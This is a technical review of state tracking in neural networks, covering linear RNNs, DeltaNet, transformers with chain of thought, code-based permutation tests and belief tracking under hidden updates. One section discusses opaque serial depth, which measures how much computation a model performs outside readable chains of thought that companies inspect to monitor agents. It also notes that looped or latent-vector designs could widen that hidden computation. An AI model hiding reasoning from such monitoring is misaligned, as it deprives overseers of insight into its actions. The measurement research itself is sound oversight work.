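Trained networks store far less than their hidden states have room for. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained single layers of several linear RNNs on random key-value pairs. The number of pairs a layer could recall grew in proportion to the size of its hidden state, at about one pair per 32 numbers. Changing the number of parameters while holding the hidden state size fixed made little difference. A pair carries at most 24 bits, and 32 numbers of 16 bits have room for 512, so the networks used under a twentieth of the space.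 Accuracy declined smoothly as the number of pairs increased.

Even at that rate, one DeltaNet layer of the size used in language models retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a text of 16,000 tokens.

Ordinary training leaves most of this capacity unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained language models of about 340 million parameters, showed them a passage of 2,048 tokens twice, and measured how well they predicted the second copy. The transformer got 95% of the tokens right and DeltaNet 56%. With a passage of 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored about 50%, no better than if it had never seen the first copy. After further training on copying alone, it scored 99.8%, with a hidden state of the same size. (Its accuracy on text it had not seen before fell from 49% to 22%.)

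Linear RNNs are probably weak at recall because ordinary text rarely requires it. The researchers counted rare word pairs that had already occurred in the same text as tests of recall, and found that these made up only 1.7% of tokens. So they repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to tokens that a model predicts better with a long context. Doing this for the last fifth of training raised the linear RNNs' accuracy at extracting facts from documents by 18.5 percentage points on average. It also closed the gap to an ordinarily trained transformer on rare pairs that had occurred much earlier in the text, but raised perplexity on general text by about two points. Transformers also improved with this kind of training, so part of the gap would reappear if both architectures received it.

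## Does writing out the intermediate states solve the problem?

The transformers in the earlier sections mostly had to answer directly, but most current language models write a chain of thought and read it back. Suppose a transformer gets the three swaps of the five cups and writes down the order after each one. To write the second order, C B E D A, it needs only the first order, C B A D E, which it has just written, and the second swap, which is in the prompt. Each step works this way, however many swaps came before. The written order stores the current state, as the hidden state does in a recurrent network. The transformer also runs through all its layers again for each token it writes, so a longer list gets more computation.

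### Finding the next update

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that writing out the intermediate states works for every finite automaton. For each automaton, there is a transformer with a fixed number of layers that handles any list of $n$ updates in $n + 1$ written steps.

The hard part of the proof is finding the right swap to apply next, because the swaps aren't numbered in the text. Each position in the prompt attends equally to everything before it, with a value of 1 on a start marker and 0 on all other tokens, so swap 2 gets 1/2 and swap 3 gets 1/3. Each written state does the same, but attends only to the marker and the earlier written states, so the state that needs swap 2 next also gets 1/2. The network turns these fractions into vectors whose dot product is 1 if the fractions are equal and smaller otherwise, so attention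 can pick out the matching swap. The feed-forward network then looks up the new order in a table. Five cups have 120 orders and 10 possible swaps, so their table has 1,200 entries.

The proof uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly generalised normalisation step, and shows only that suitable parameters exist. In practice the fetching can fail, as it did when Code World Model copied the wrong command from long programs.

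He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained four-layer transformers on the A5 word problem and had them write the running product after every element. The networks got every answer right at lengths up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished chains with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. The researchers also prove that no training method can prevent this fall on long enough lists, although for A5 the proof relies on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1.

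### How few steps are enough?

A very short chain adds almost nothing. Suppose a network may write ten tokens, each a 0 or a 1, about a list of 1,024 updates, so that only 1,024 chains are possible. A circuit can hold a copy of the network for each chain, check all the copies at once to find the chain the network would write, and read off its answer. The circuit is larger, but its depth still doesn't grow with the length of the list, $n$. The same construction works whenever the chain's length grows only like $\log n$, because the number of possible chains is then polynomial in $n$. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) lists among the few known lower bounds the result that chains of logarithmic length leave transformers inside TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, transformers therefore need longer chains to compose permutations of five objects at every length.

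*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger bound for hard attention, under which parity needs a number of written steps proportional to the length of the input. The proof extends Hahn's argument from transformers that answer directly to those that write out a chain. Fixing a constant number of additional input bits for each written token determines the whole chain and the answer. If the chain is much shorter than the input, most bits therefore have no influence on the answer once these are fixed. The same argument shows that, for any finite automaton that answers yes or no, a hard-attention transformer needs either no chain or one of linear length.

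This bound doesn't apply to real models, because soft attention can average. A network that could combine four updates in one pass would need to write only every fourth state, but trained networks have benefited little from skipping states. On parity strings of up to 500 bits, Amiri and colleagues' transformers succeeded if they wrote at least about every third intermediate result. On A5, He and colleagues found that skipping any of the steps left accuracy at the level of guessing. Yet their four-layer networks could track about 30 elements in a single pass when trained to predict the running product at every position. Four layers are therefore enough to combine two elements, so the shortened chains probably failed because of how the networks were trained.

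### What the writing costs

The text grows with the number of updates. Code World Model uses 23 tokens per step, so a thousand updates take 23,000 tokens, and each new token attends to all the earlier ones. A recurrent layer that can swap values in its state can track the same updates without writing any tokens.

Errors also accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, makes its errors independently and never corrects one, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$.

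| Accuracy per step | All right after 50 steps | All right after 1,000 steps | Steps until half the runs have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 90% | 6,931 |

Error correction would improve these figures a great deal. If a model with 99.9% accuracy per step did each step three times and kept the majority answer, it would make an error in about three steps per million, and 99.7% of its runs would complete 1,000 steps without an error. This assumes that the three attempts fail independently, which is doubtful when one model reads the same text three times.

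*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) fitted the formula to five models that wrote out their steps on tasks of 5 to 50 steps. The models are now old and had no special reasoning training. In the best case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tracked seven variables through shifts and arithmetic with a fitted accuracy of 98.7% per step. It got 55% of the 50-step problems right, close to the 52% the formula gives. At that rate, about two runs in a million would get through 1,000 steps without an error.

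The formula fits less well on a second task, in which the model rotates and shifts the entries of a 3 × 3 grid. Claude's fitted rate of 92.9% implies 48% accuracy at ten steps, but Claude got 25%. Between 35 and 50 steps, the formula implies about 5% on average, but Claude got 12%. Chapra and colleagues expect the formula to be too optimistic, because an error spoils the text that the model reads in later steps. But the formula already counts a run as failed at its first error. More likely, some problems are easier than others and make up most of the long runs that succeed. Some answers were also correct by luck, since 21% of Claude's correct answers on the grid followed a wrong intermediate step.

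Writing out the intermediate states helps only if each step is easy. In a third task, each update adds an alliance or a rivalry among ten agents, and the model has to work out everything that follows from it. One new alliance can affect many of the 45 pairs, so the model can't find the next state with a simple lookup. The five models failed 1,953 of 2,000 attempts. About three quarters of the 47 successes were on problems with five updates, and Claude produced all the others.

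Even a larger model can fail when each step is a plain lookup. He et al. gave Qwen3 models the A5 problem in words, as rotations of an object with 60 orientations. The prompt stated where each rotation leads from every orientation. Using its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B named the final orientation correctly 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight.

### Does the architecture still matter?

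If text could fully replace the hidden state, a model that reasons in writing would gain nothing from recurrent layers. Rawat, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs*, tested this on the seven-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid. The two share their training data and recipe. The researchers tested two variants of each, one that answers directly in at most 40 tokens and one trained to reason first, with a limit of 6,000 tokens. Each model got 100 problems at every difficulty level.

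In one task, a model is given a list of planets from a real catalogue, with a property of each planet assigned to a variable. It then has to follow updates that rearrange the variables and choose which of two planets the first variable ends up pointing to. Among the models that answered directly, the hybrid did better on smaller problems, but the accuracy of both models fell towards chance as the numbers of planets and updates grew together. The reasoning variants did much better on the larger problems, though both eventually declined.

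The other task is permutation composition presented as a physics problem. Particles of equal mass collide in pairs and exchange velocities, and the model picks the final velocity of one particle from four options. Without reasoning, both architectures scored between 27% and 40% at every size, where guessing gives 25%. With reasoning, both were nearly perfect on small problems. At 32 particles and 32 collisions, the transformer dropped to 49% while the hybrid still scored 93%. At 64 of each, the transformer scored 3% and the hybrid 45%, counting unreadable answers as wrong. About 97% of the hybrid's readable answers at that size were right, so it lost most of its points by failing to finish with a readable answer.

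Rawat and colleagues suggest that recurrent layers help to keep a long chain of computation stable, but there are other explanations. Writing all 64 velocities after each of 64 collisions takes 4,096 numbers, before any names or punctuation, so a model that writes full states could easily hit the 6,000-token limit. Larger problems also add mostly irrelevant collisions, while the chain of relevant ones hardly grows. Each collision involves only two particles, so a given velocity passes from one particle to another about twice on average, whether there are 32 particles and 32 collisions or 64 of each. A model could therefore trace the answer backwards in a few steps.

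The two reasoning models may also differ in training. The hybrid's name indicates that it is a checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning, and the transformer's doesn't, so the transformer may have had further training that changed how long it reasons. Rawat and colleagues call their results suggestive because they tested few models and tasks.

### A task on which a hybrid can write less

*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) proves a clear advantage for hybrids on one small task. The model reads $n$ bits and then an index $j$, and must output bit $j$, flipped if the list has an odd number of ones. For the bits 1 0 1 1 and $j = 2$, bit 2 is 0 and the list has three ones, so the answer is 1.

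A hybrid can answer without writing anything. One Gated DeltaNet layer tracks the parity, an attention layer reads the index and another fetches the bit. (Steifer writes every bit twice in the input, which lets the recurrent layer use rounding to flip its state without negative eigenvalues.)

A recurrent network alone fails no matter how much it writes, unless its hidden state grows with the length of the list. The counting argument is the same as for plain recall.

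Attention alone needs a chain that grows at least like a power of $n$. The proof again puts every possible chain into one constant-depth circuit, whose size grows exponentially with $S$, the maximum number of tokens in the chain. With fixed-precision numbers, the circuit needs only AND, OR and NOT gates. Håstad showed in the 1980s that such circuits, at depth $d$, need a size exponential in $n^{1/(d-1)}$ to compute parity, so $S$ must be at least about $n^{1/(d-1)}$. This bound is weak for a deep network. With $d = 11$ and a million bits, it is about four tokens, before constant factors.

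Unlike the Olmo Hybrid theorem, this result does not rely on an unproven conjecture, but it does assume fixed precision. A transformer whose numerical precision grows with the input length can count the ones, and so could solve the task in a single pass.

### How much computation goes unwritten

A model that has to write its states down leaves a record that people can inspect. Companies use these records to check what AI agents are doing, which is one reason researchers now measure how much a model can compute between written steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that passes through no readable intermediate step. For a standard transformer, this depth is proportional to the number of layers.

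*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a readable step more precisely. Text counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce ordinary human-readable material and nobody has since turned its tokens into a code for something else. By this measure, the opaque serial depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years.

A model's depth limits how much computation it can do without writing out intermediate steps, but a model may not use all of that capacity. In a single pass, He and colleagues' small networks tracked about 8 elements of A5 with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. The Qwen3 models have far more layers, yet without a chain of thought none of them scored above 3% on the rotation puzzle, even with only four rotations. They had enough layers to track four rotations but had presumably never learned to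 use them for this task.

The question has become more pressing with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Fortune (2026) reported uses a looped transformer, a design that runs some layers repeatedly before writing the next token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, objected that the coverage had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited the looping. According to Sheffield and colleagues, he put the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A factor of two could matter for state tracking, because a network that merges updates in pairs could in principle square the length of list it handles by doubling its depth. In He and colleagues' experiments, each doubling of depth multiplied that length by nearly four.

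A larger change would come from models that pass hidden vectors, instead of words, from one token to the next. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that such designs could greatly increase the unwritten depth, because the hidden computation could then run through the whole text. A transformer built that way is a recurrent network and could carry a state forward without writing it down.

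## What changes when the permutation test is written as code?

Most of the networks compared so far were trained in the tagging setup, with a correction after every update. Ordinary text shows the state much less often. A program lists its commands but prints a value only now and then, and a story may mention who holds a coin once in ten pages. Siems and colleagues therefore doubt that the usual test transfers to language models, which learn only by predicting the next token.

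### How much feedback a network gets

Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how much the format matters by giving networks the same sums in three forms. One example is adding the list 2 1 0 3 4 modulo 5. In the first form, the network gives only the total, 0. In the second, it reads the whole list and then writes the running totals, 2 3 3 1 0. In the third, called tagging, it gives each running total at the position of the number just added.

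The transformer needed about 1,700 examples to learn lists of up to 20 numbers when it wrote the totals after reading the list, and two million with tagging. It learned only the smallest cases when trained on the final total alone. The recurrent networks did best with tagging. They struggled to write the totals after reading the list because they had to remember all of it, but they learned much larger cases than the transformer from the final total alone.

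Tagging is thus the easiest format for recurrent networks and a hard one for transformers, so the format may account for part of the gap between architectures on the standard test. (Feedback is not the only difference, since a transformer that writes the totals out also gets extra steps of computation.)

### A Python session with occasional prints

Siems and colleagues put the task into Python sessions like this one:

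```
>>> a, b, c, d, e = 3, 1, 4, 5, 9
>>> a, b, c, d, e = d, a, e, c, b
>>> a, b, c, d, e = b, e, c, a, d
>>> print(c)
9
>>> a, b, c, d, e = e, c, a, b, d
>>> a, b, c, d, e = c, a, d, b, e
>>> print(b)
4
```

The network is trained to predict every token of this text. The commands are random, so it cannot predict them, but it can predict the 9 and the 4 if it knows the state. To get the 4, it has to see that b took its value from a, which took it from e, then from d, then from c, which started at 4. The first print doesn't help, because it shows where the 9 went.

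Printing all the values at that point (3 1 9 5 4) would have made the first two commands irrelevant. With such a print after every command, the network would only apply one command at a time to values it can read, as Code World Model does. Rahmani compares these printed states to checkpoints that reset any accumulated error.

Partial prints are weaker checkpoints, but they still shorten the task. Suppose each print shows one of the five variables, chosen at random. A network that traces a value backwards then has a one in five chance of finding it at each earlier print, so it goes back five prints on average. That is about five commands if there is a print after every command, and about forty if there is a print after every eight. The gap between prints, which Siems and colleagues call the reveal spacing, therefore controls how much tracking the network has to do.

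### Fine-tuning a transformer and training from scratch

In the first experiment, Siems and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, on sessions of 64 commands with five variables. They varied the spacing from 1 to 4. When each command swapped two variables, the model's accuracy fell quickly as prints became rarer. The model did not learn the task when each command rearranged the variables arbitrarily.

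The second experiment compared three networks of about 280 million parameters, all trained from scratch: a transformer, the original DeltaNet, and DeltaNet with the negative eigenvalues that Grazzi and colleagues introduced. Each command rearranged five variables arbitrarily. Training had four stages of 15,000 sessions each.

| | Commands | Commands per print | Prints per session |
|---|---|---|---|
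| Stage one | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Stage two | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Stage three | 32 | 4 | 8 |
| Stage four | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| Test | 128 | 16 | 8 |

Each stage doubles the number of commands but keeps the number of prints the same. The network first learns what one command does, then has to carry the result over longer and longer gaps. Only DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned to track the state, and it did so with all five random starts. It stayed accurate on sessions that were longer and had wider gaps than any in training.

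The transformer probably did not fail for lack of layers. It had 18, and the formula that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their trained networks gives about 130 updates for that depth. But those networks learned from 100 million lists with a correction at every position, and this one saw 60,000 sessions with eight prints each, or 480,000 prints in all. The experiment shows that DeltaNet can learn from this little feedback and the transformer can't. It leaves open what the transformer would do with far more. (*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also reports transformers that failed to learn tasks with swaps, even at the lengths they trained on.)

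DeltaNet succeeded here even though it had failed on arbitrary rearrangements of five objects in Grazzi and colleagues' tagging experiments. In those experiments, each token encoded a whole rearrangement, so a layer had only one update, and thus one swap, in which to apply it. A Python command names ten variables, and a layer makes an update at each token, so it has enough updates for the up to four swaps that a rearrangement can take. If this explains the difference, writing the test as code made it easier for DeltaNet in one respect, even though it also removed most of the feedback.

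### One head does the swapping

Each head in a DeltaNet layer has its own key and its own strength $\beta$, which must be 2 for a swap. Siems and colleagues ran a session of 512 commands through the trained network and recorded $\beta$ for every head. In many heads $\beta$ rose above 1 at times, but it was consistently near 2 in only one of the 144, head 3 in layer 12.

Its keys also lay in a space with far fewer dimensions than the keys of any other head. We would expect this of a head that swaps five stored values, because the keys for all ten possible swaps fit into four dimensions.

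To test whether the network relied on this head, Siems and colleagues gradually scaled down $\beta$ in one head of layer 12 at a time until the maximum $\beta$ was 1 instead of 2, which rules out swaps. They measured accuracy on sessions of 64 commands with a print after every two. Accuracy dropped sharply when they scaled head 3 and did not change when they scaled any of the other seven heads.

Siems and colleagues conclude that this head alone enables the network to track the state. Their intervention shows that the network needs head 3, but they scaled only the heads of layer 12. Other layers must at least process the commands and determine which variables to exchange, so head 3 probably depends heavily on them.

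### When a program hides its updates

In these sessions, every command is visible and has one possible effect. In real programs the effect is often uncertain, and Siems and colleagues describe three ways this happens.

A program may branch on something the text doesn't show, such as a random number, the contents of a file or a reply from a web service.

A model may also skip part of the computation, as the debugger-like model of Beck and colleagues does when it jumps ahead. The code still fully determines the values the model reaches, but the model is uncertain about them because it skipped the steps that produce them.

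The third case is reasoning backwards from a result to the input that produced it. Beck and colleagues point out that many different orderings produce the same sorted list, and that infinitely many pairs of numbers have the same sum. Their larger model got 83.2% of CRUXEval's outputs right but only 66.5% of its inputs, even though the benchmark accepts any input that gives the required output. A smaller model with 1.8 billion parameters got 57.7% of the outputs and 53.6% of the inputs.

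In all these cases, the best a model can do is assign a probability to each possible state. Next-token training rewards this directly. If a variable is equally likely to be 3 or 9, a model that gives each a probability of one half will predict the printed value better on average than one that puts all its probability on one of them.

### A coin flip and a print

Siems and colleagues work through the smallest example. A program holds two variables and runs this line:

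```
if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a
```

There are two possible states, the original order and the swapped one. Before the line the belief is (1, 0), and after it the belief is (1/2, 1/2). The program then prints a, which has its original value. That rules out the swapped order, so the second entry becomes 0, leaving (1/2, 0). Probabilities must add up to 1, so we divide by the total and get (1, 0), which means the order is known again.

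The general rule has the same three parts. Let $b_t$ be the belief, $Z$ the matrix that sets every state inconsistent with a print to 0, and $T$ the matrix that spreads probability over the states that can follow. Then

$$b_{t+1} = \frac{T Z\, b_t}{\lVert T Z\, b_t \rVert_1},$$

where the denominator is the sum of the entries. The two matrices depend only on the text, so a linear RNN can apply them. The division is the problem. Its divisor depends on the current belief, and a linear RNN's update matrix may depend only on the current input.

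With two variables, a print reveals the whole state, so a linear RNN can handle it by multiplying its hidden state by zero and adding (1, 0). Programs without coin flips also cause no difficulty, because a belief that is certain stays certain under every command. The difficulty arises when prints rule out some states but leave several others possible.

### Why the numbers shrink

Siems and colleagues give a three-state sequence that causes this trouble. Imagine a program running in mode A or mode B, but nobody knows which. In every round a coin flip may stop it for good, but a log line then shows that it is still running. A linear RNN can leave out the division and let a later step rescale the result. The entries below stand for stopped, mode A and mode B.

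| Event | Correct belief | Stored by the linear RNN |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| The program may stop | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| The log shows it running | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/4, 1/4 |
| The program may stop | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 |
| The log shows it running | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/8, 1/8 |

The stored numbers always have the right proportions, so the rescaling works at first. But they halve in every round, because their sum is the probability of the whole log so far, which shrinks as the log grows. After ten rounds each is about 0.0005, smaller than many of a trained network's errors. After 24 rounds they are exactly zero in the standard 16-bit number format. In bfloat16, the format that Siems and colleagues used for training, they stay above zero for about 130 rounds.

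A network could compensate by doubling its numbers at every coin flip, which would keep them stable on this log. But on a log with the same coin flips and no reports, the entry for "stopped" would go 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. No fixed factor works for both logs, and DeltaNet can't amplify its hidden state anyway. A non-linear RNN can divide at every step, so its numbers stay at one half.

Instead of storing one probability for each of the 120 possible orders of five variables, a network can store its belief about a permutation as a 5 × 5 table with the probability that each position holds each value. This table is easier to correct. When a print shows that position 2 holds value 2, the network clears that row and column and writes a 1 where they meet, regardless of the previous entries. As long as the code regularly prints all the variables, each entry is corrected before it degrades much.

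It still fails if the prints are badly placed. Suppose a program with three values repeatedly swaps the second and third with probability one half, then prints that position 2 still holds value 2. Value 3 must then be in position 3, but the program never prints this, so the entry for value 3 in position 3 falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and eventually vanishes.

The table also loses information that the full list keeps. Suppose a program flips a coin and either swaps both a with b and c with d, or swaps neither pair. If a print then shows that a has not changed, c can't have changed either. The table stores the probabilities for each position separately, so it doesn't record that the swaps happen together, and the probability that c has changed stays at one half.

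Siems and colleagues argue that the belief can take far too many values for the network to track it like any other automaton, even though a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. With ten levels of probability for each free entry of the table, five variables give $10^{16}$ beliefs and ten variables give $10^{81}$.

These arguments do not prove that no linear RNN can track beliefs. They cover the two natural ways of storing a belief, and the failures require sequences chosen to cause them. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, *Learning State-Tracking from Code*, claims only that such sequences exist. The comparison with non-linear RNNs also rests on arithmetic. Siems and colleagues report no results for a trained non-linear network on texts with hidden updates, so it is unknown whether such a network would learn the division.

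### Storing logarithms, or storing uncertainty

Linear RNNs do well in practice on many reinforcement-learning tasks in which an agent sees only noisy signs of the true state. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with a linear RNN that stores the logarithm of each state's probability. Evidence multiplies the probabilities, so a linear RNN can update their logarithms by adding. A known permutation only reorders the stored values. They prove that a linear RNN can reproduce the correct probabilities exactly when every transition is a known permutation, however noisy the observations are. The stored numbers also don't vanish, because halving a probability repeatedly only subtracts the same amount from its logarithm each time.

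Coin flips become the hard part because, after a possible swap, a state's new probability is the average of two old ones, and the logarithm of an average isn't a linear function of the two logarithms. Zhao and colleagues address this for the case where surprises are rare. If the state departs from its expected path with a small probability $\varepsilon$, a linear RNN that gradually fades old evidence picks the wrong state at a rate proportional to $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$, and the error of the best non-linear method shrinks in the same way. This result would cover a program that behaves predictably apart from an occasional failure, but a swap with probability one half is far too frequent for it to apply.

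Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Linear Attention*, change the update itself. Their layer is based on the Kalman filter, a classical method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. For each number in its hidden state it also keeps a precision $\lambda$, which is high when the number is well known. In one step the number is multiplied by $a$, random drift adds a variance of $q$, and a new measurement adds a precision of $r$. The new precision is

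$$\lambda' = \frac{\lambda}{a^2 + q\lambda} + r = \frac{(1 + rq)\lambda + ra^2}{q\lambda + a^2}.$$

This is non-linear, because $\lambda$ appears in the denominator. But it is a ratio of two straight-line functions of $\lambda$, and composing two such ratios gives another. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices therefore merges two steps into one, so an associative scan still works. The precision, a measure of the layer's current certainty, controls how strongly each new token changes the hidden state.

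Shaj and colleagues found that one or two blocks of this layer were enough for the A5 word problem, even as the lists grew. Every update in that task is known, so the result is evidence about ordinary state tracking, not about coin flips. The layer also keeps a separate precision for each number but nothing for pairs of numbers, so on its own it cannot record that two swaps either both happened or both didn't.

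## Do language models need the hardest kind of state tracking?

Most lines of ordinary code are easier to follow than the five cups, although a program that hides the outcome of a random swap is harder. After `x = 3`, for example, a reader who wants the value of x can ignore everything above that line. In November 2026, Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal asked in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* whether these easier cases matter more in practice than permutation composition, and whether they already explain the differences between architectures. They also wrote the 2024 paper on state-space models that helped make permutations the usual test.

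### One program at four levels

Petty and colleagues sort state tracking into four levels. The table shows a small program for each level, and each program starts with a = 4, b = 7 and c = 1. The `%` sign gives the remainder after division.

| | Constant | Reassignment | Increment | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step one | `a = 4`, `b = 7` | `a = 7`, `b = 4` | `a = (a + 3) % 10`, `b = (b + 7) % 10` | `a, b = b, a` |
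| Step two | `c = 1` | `c = 9` | `c = 9` | `c = 9` |
| Step three | `b = 7`, `c = 1` | `b = 9`, `c = 4` | `b = (b + 5) % 10`, `c = (c + 5) % 10` | `b, c = c, b` |
| Final a, b, c | 4, 7, 1 | 7, 9, 4 | 7, 9, 4 | 7, 9, 4 |

Suppose we want the final value of b. With constants, any line that sets b gives the answer, because they all set it to 7. With reassignment, we need the last line that sets b. With increments, we need every change to b, but their order doesn't matter. The sum 7 + 7 + 5 is 19, which is 9 modulo 10. With swaps, b ends up with a 9 that the program assigned to c, and we have to work out which variable held which value to find it.

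In algebraic terms, the constant level is r-trivial, the reassignment level is aperiodic, the increment level is solvable and the swap level is general finite. At the constant level, once an update has changed the state, no later update can change it back. At the reassignment level, a variable can go from 3 to 8 and back to 3, but repeating a single update soon stops having any effect. Repeating an increment or a swap can return the state to where it started. Adding 3 modulo 10 ten times restores the original number, and two identical swaps cancel. The increment level also includes S3 and S4, where the order of updates matters, because those groups are solvable. S5 is not solvable, so only the swap level includes it.

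The first two levels are close to plain recall, since some line of the text contains the answer. Much of the boxes task works this way, and the models that Tang and colleagues examined solved it by retrieving the relevant statements after the question appeared.

### Flip-flops, counters and the Krohn–Rhodes theorem

The hierarchy is based on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which Liu and colleagues used to build transformers that simulate solvable automata. According to the theorem, a cascade of simple machines can simulate any finite automaton. The first machine reads the input, and each later machine reads the input and the states of the machines before it. The method for tracking three cups was a cascade of two counters, one for swaps and one for rotations.

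Grazzi and colleagues quote a version of the theorem in which every input either permutes a machine's states or sends them all to the same state (a reset). This version guarantees a cascade of at most $2^{|Q|}$ machines for an automaton with $|Q|$ states. The three cups have six possible orders, so the bound is 64 machines, although two are enough.

Resets need only one type of component, the flip-flop, which has two states and three inputs: write 0, write 1 and do nothing. Liu and colleagues used it as a test of memory in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023). A variable with four possible values takes two flip-flops, one for each bit. Permutations need more types of component, because they break down into many different simple groups (*Effective Theories for Circuits and Automata*, 2011). A simple group is one that cannot be broken down further.

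| Level | Components that a cascade needs |
|---|---|
| Constant | Flags that an update can set but never clear |
| Reassignment | Flip-flops |
| Increment | Flip-flops, and counters modulo a prime number |
| Swap | All of these, and non-commutative simple groups, of which A5 is the smallest |

### Where each architecture falls

Petty and colleagues use the decomposition to classify architectures. A network that can run each component in a few layers can run the whole cascade by stacking those layers.

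A Gated DeltaNet (GDN) layer implements a flip-flop directly. It stores the variable in a row of its hidden state, and a full-strength write erases the row and writes the new value. This requires no negative eigenvalues, so GDN can handle every task at the reassignment level without them.

For transformers, the proof uses averaging hard attention, an idealised form that splits all the weight equally among the best-matching positions. To find the latest write, the network adds to each match score a small bonus that grows with position. A counter modulo a prime takes eight layers, most of them to compute the remainder, so three cups would take 16. The method described earlier takes only two layers, but no single network of that kind works at all lengths.

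*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) reviews results that place transformers that use less precise numbers much lower. The table combines these placements, each of which describes what a model could do at every input length with suitable parameters.

| Architecture | Precision of its numbers | Levels it can handle |
|---|---|---|
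| Transformer | Fixed | Constant |
| Transformer | Fixed, except inside attention | Constant and part of reassignment |
| Transformer with averaging hard attention | About $\log n$ bits | Constant, reassignment and increment |
| GDN without negative eigenvalues | Fixed | Constant, reassignment and part of increment |
| GDN with negative eigenvalues | Fixed | All four |

The third row excludes swaps only if TC0 is smaller than NC1. It is still unknown how far ordinary attention with $\log n$ bits reaches within the first three levels. Shakerinava and colleagues find a similar boundary for diagonal state-space models with complex numbers. At finite precision, one layer cannot track any group in which order matters, and deeper networks can track only groups that break down into commutative parts in few enough steps.

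Petty and colleagues contradict themselves about the fourth row of the table. In their summary of the theory, they limit GDN without negative eigenvalues to the reassignment level, but in Theorem 1 they prove that it can solve every task at that level and also some periodic ones, because of the rounding effect described earlier. The table follows the theorem. Petty and colleagues do not know whether this version of GDN can solve all of the increment level, but they prove that a hybrid could if it had a component that takes remainders. The recurrent layers would supply the flip-flops and attention would do the counting.

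A linear RNN can also get around the restriction on eigenvalues without rounding. Petty and colleagues describe a more general linear RNN that stores two numbers and updates them with one matrix for each input letter, a or b. Both matrices have 1 as their only eigenvalue. The matrix for a adds the second number to the first, and the matrix for b subtracts the first number from the second. Reading ab repeatedly takes $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -1)$, $(0, -1)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(-1, 1)$, $(0, 1)$ and back to $(1, 0)$, so the network counts ab pairs modulo 6 in exact arithmetic. This doesn't contradict Grazzi and colleagues' theorem about parity, where the same input repeats, because neither matrix cycles on its own. GDN cannot do this because these matrices stretch some hidden states, which its updates never do.

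### Why reassignment is hard at unlimited length

Transformers are good at lookups but can't handle all reassignments, because they have trouble finding the last one. Attention has to give the latest write more weight than all the earlier writes put together, and the number of earlier writes grows with the text. A network can learn to score the latest write high enough for the text lengths in its training data and still fail on a longer text. The idealised attention in the third row of the table avoids this problem because it gives all the weight to the highest-scoring write, however small its lead.

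Yang and colleagues turned this into a precise prediction for transformers without position encodings. Earlier work suggested that these transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that can be written in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. C-RASP can express everything at the constant level but not the flip-flop. Yang and colleagues found an algorithm that determines whether a given regular language can be expressed in C-RASP.

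They tested the prediction on 125 languages. For each, they trained transformers in the tagging setup on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. They inserted a separator after each symbol and asked for the state there, so that the network could not just react to the symbol at its own position. The best networks stayed nearly perfect on languages in C-RASP, but on the others they lost accuracy soon after length 50. Transformers therefore have trouble with long inputs even when the state tracking is much easier than S5. But most language models do use position encodings, which might help them identify the latest write.

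### StateBench

Petty and colleagues built a benchmark called StateBench to compare architectures at all four levels. The program at the start of this section follows their method. They generate a sequence of swaps and reassignments over 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, then rewrite its lines to get the other three versions. All four versions have the same variables and update them in the same places, so a difference in accuracy should come from the kind of update. Sequences have 8 to 64,000 assignments, and a swap takes three because it uses a temporary variable. Each question offers one correct final state and four wrong ones, so guessing gives 20% accuracy.

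The label on the hardest level slightly overstates its difficulty. Swaps among two or four variables generate only solvable groups, since S4 is solvable. The temporary variable doesn't change this, because every swap starts by overwriting it. Only the questions with 8 or 16 variables require the kind of state tracking that separates NC1 from solvable tasks, so a model that fails on swaps of two variables fails for some other reason.

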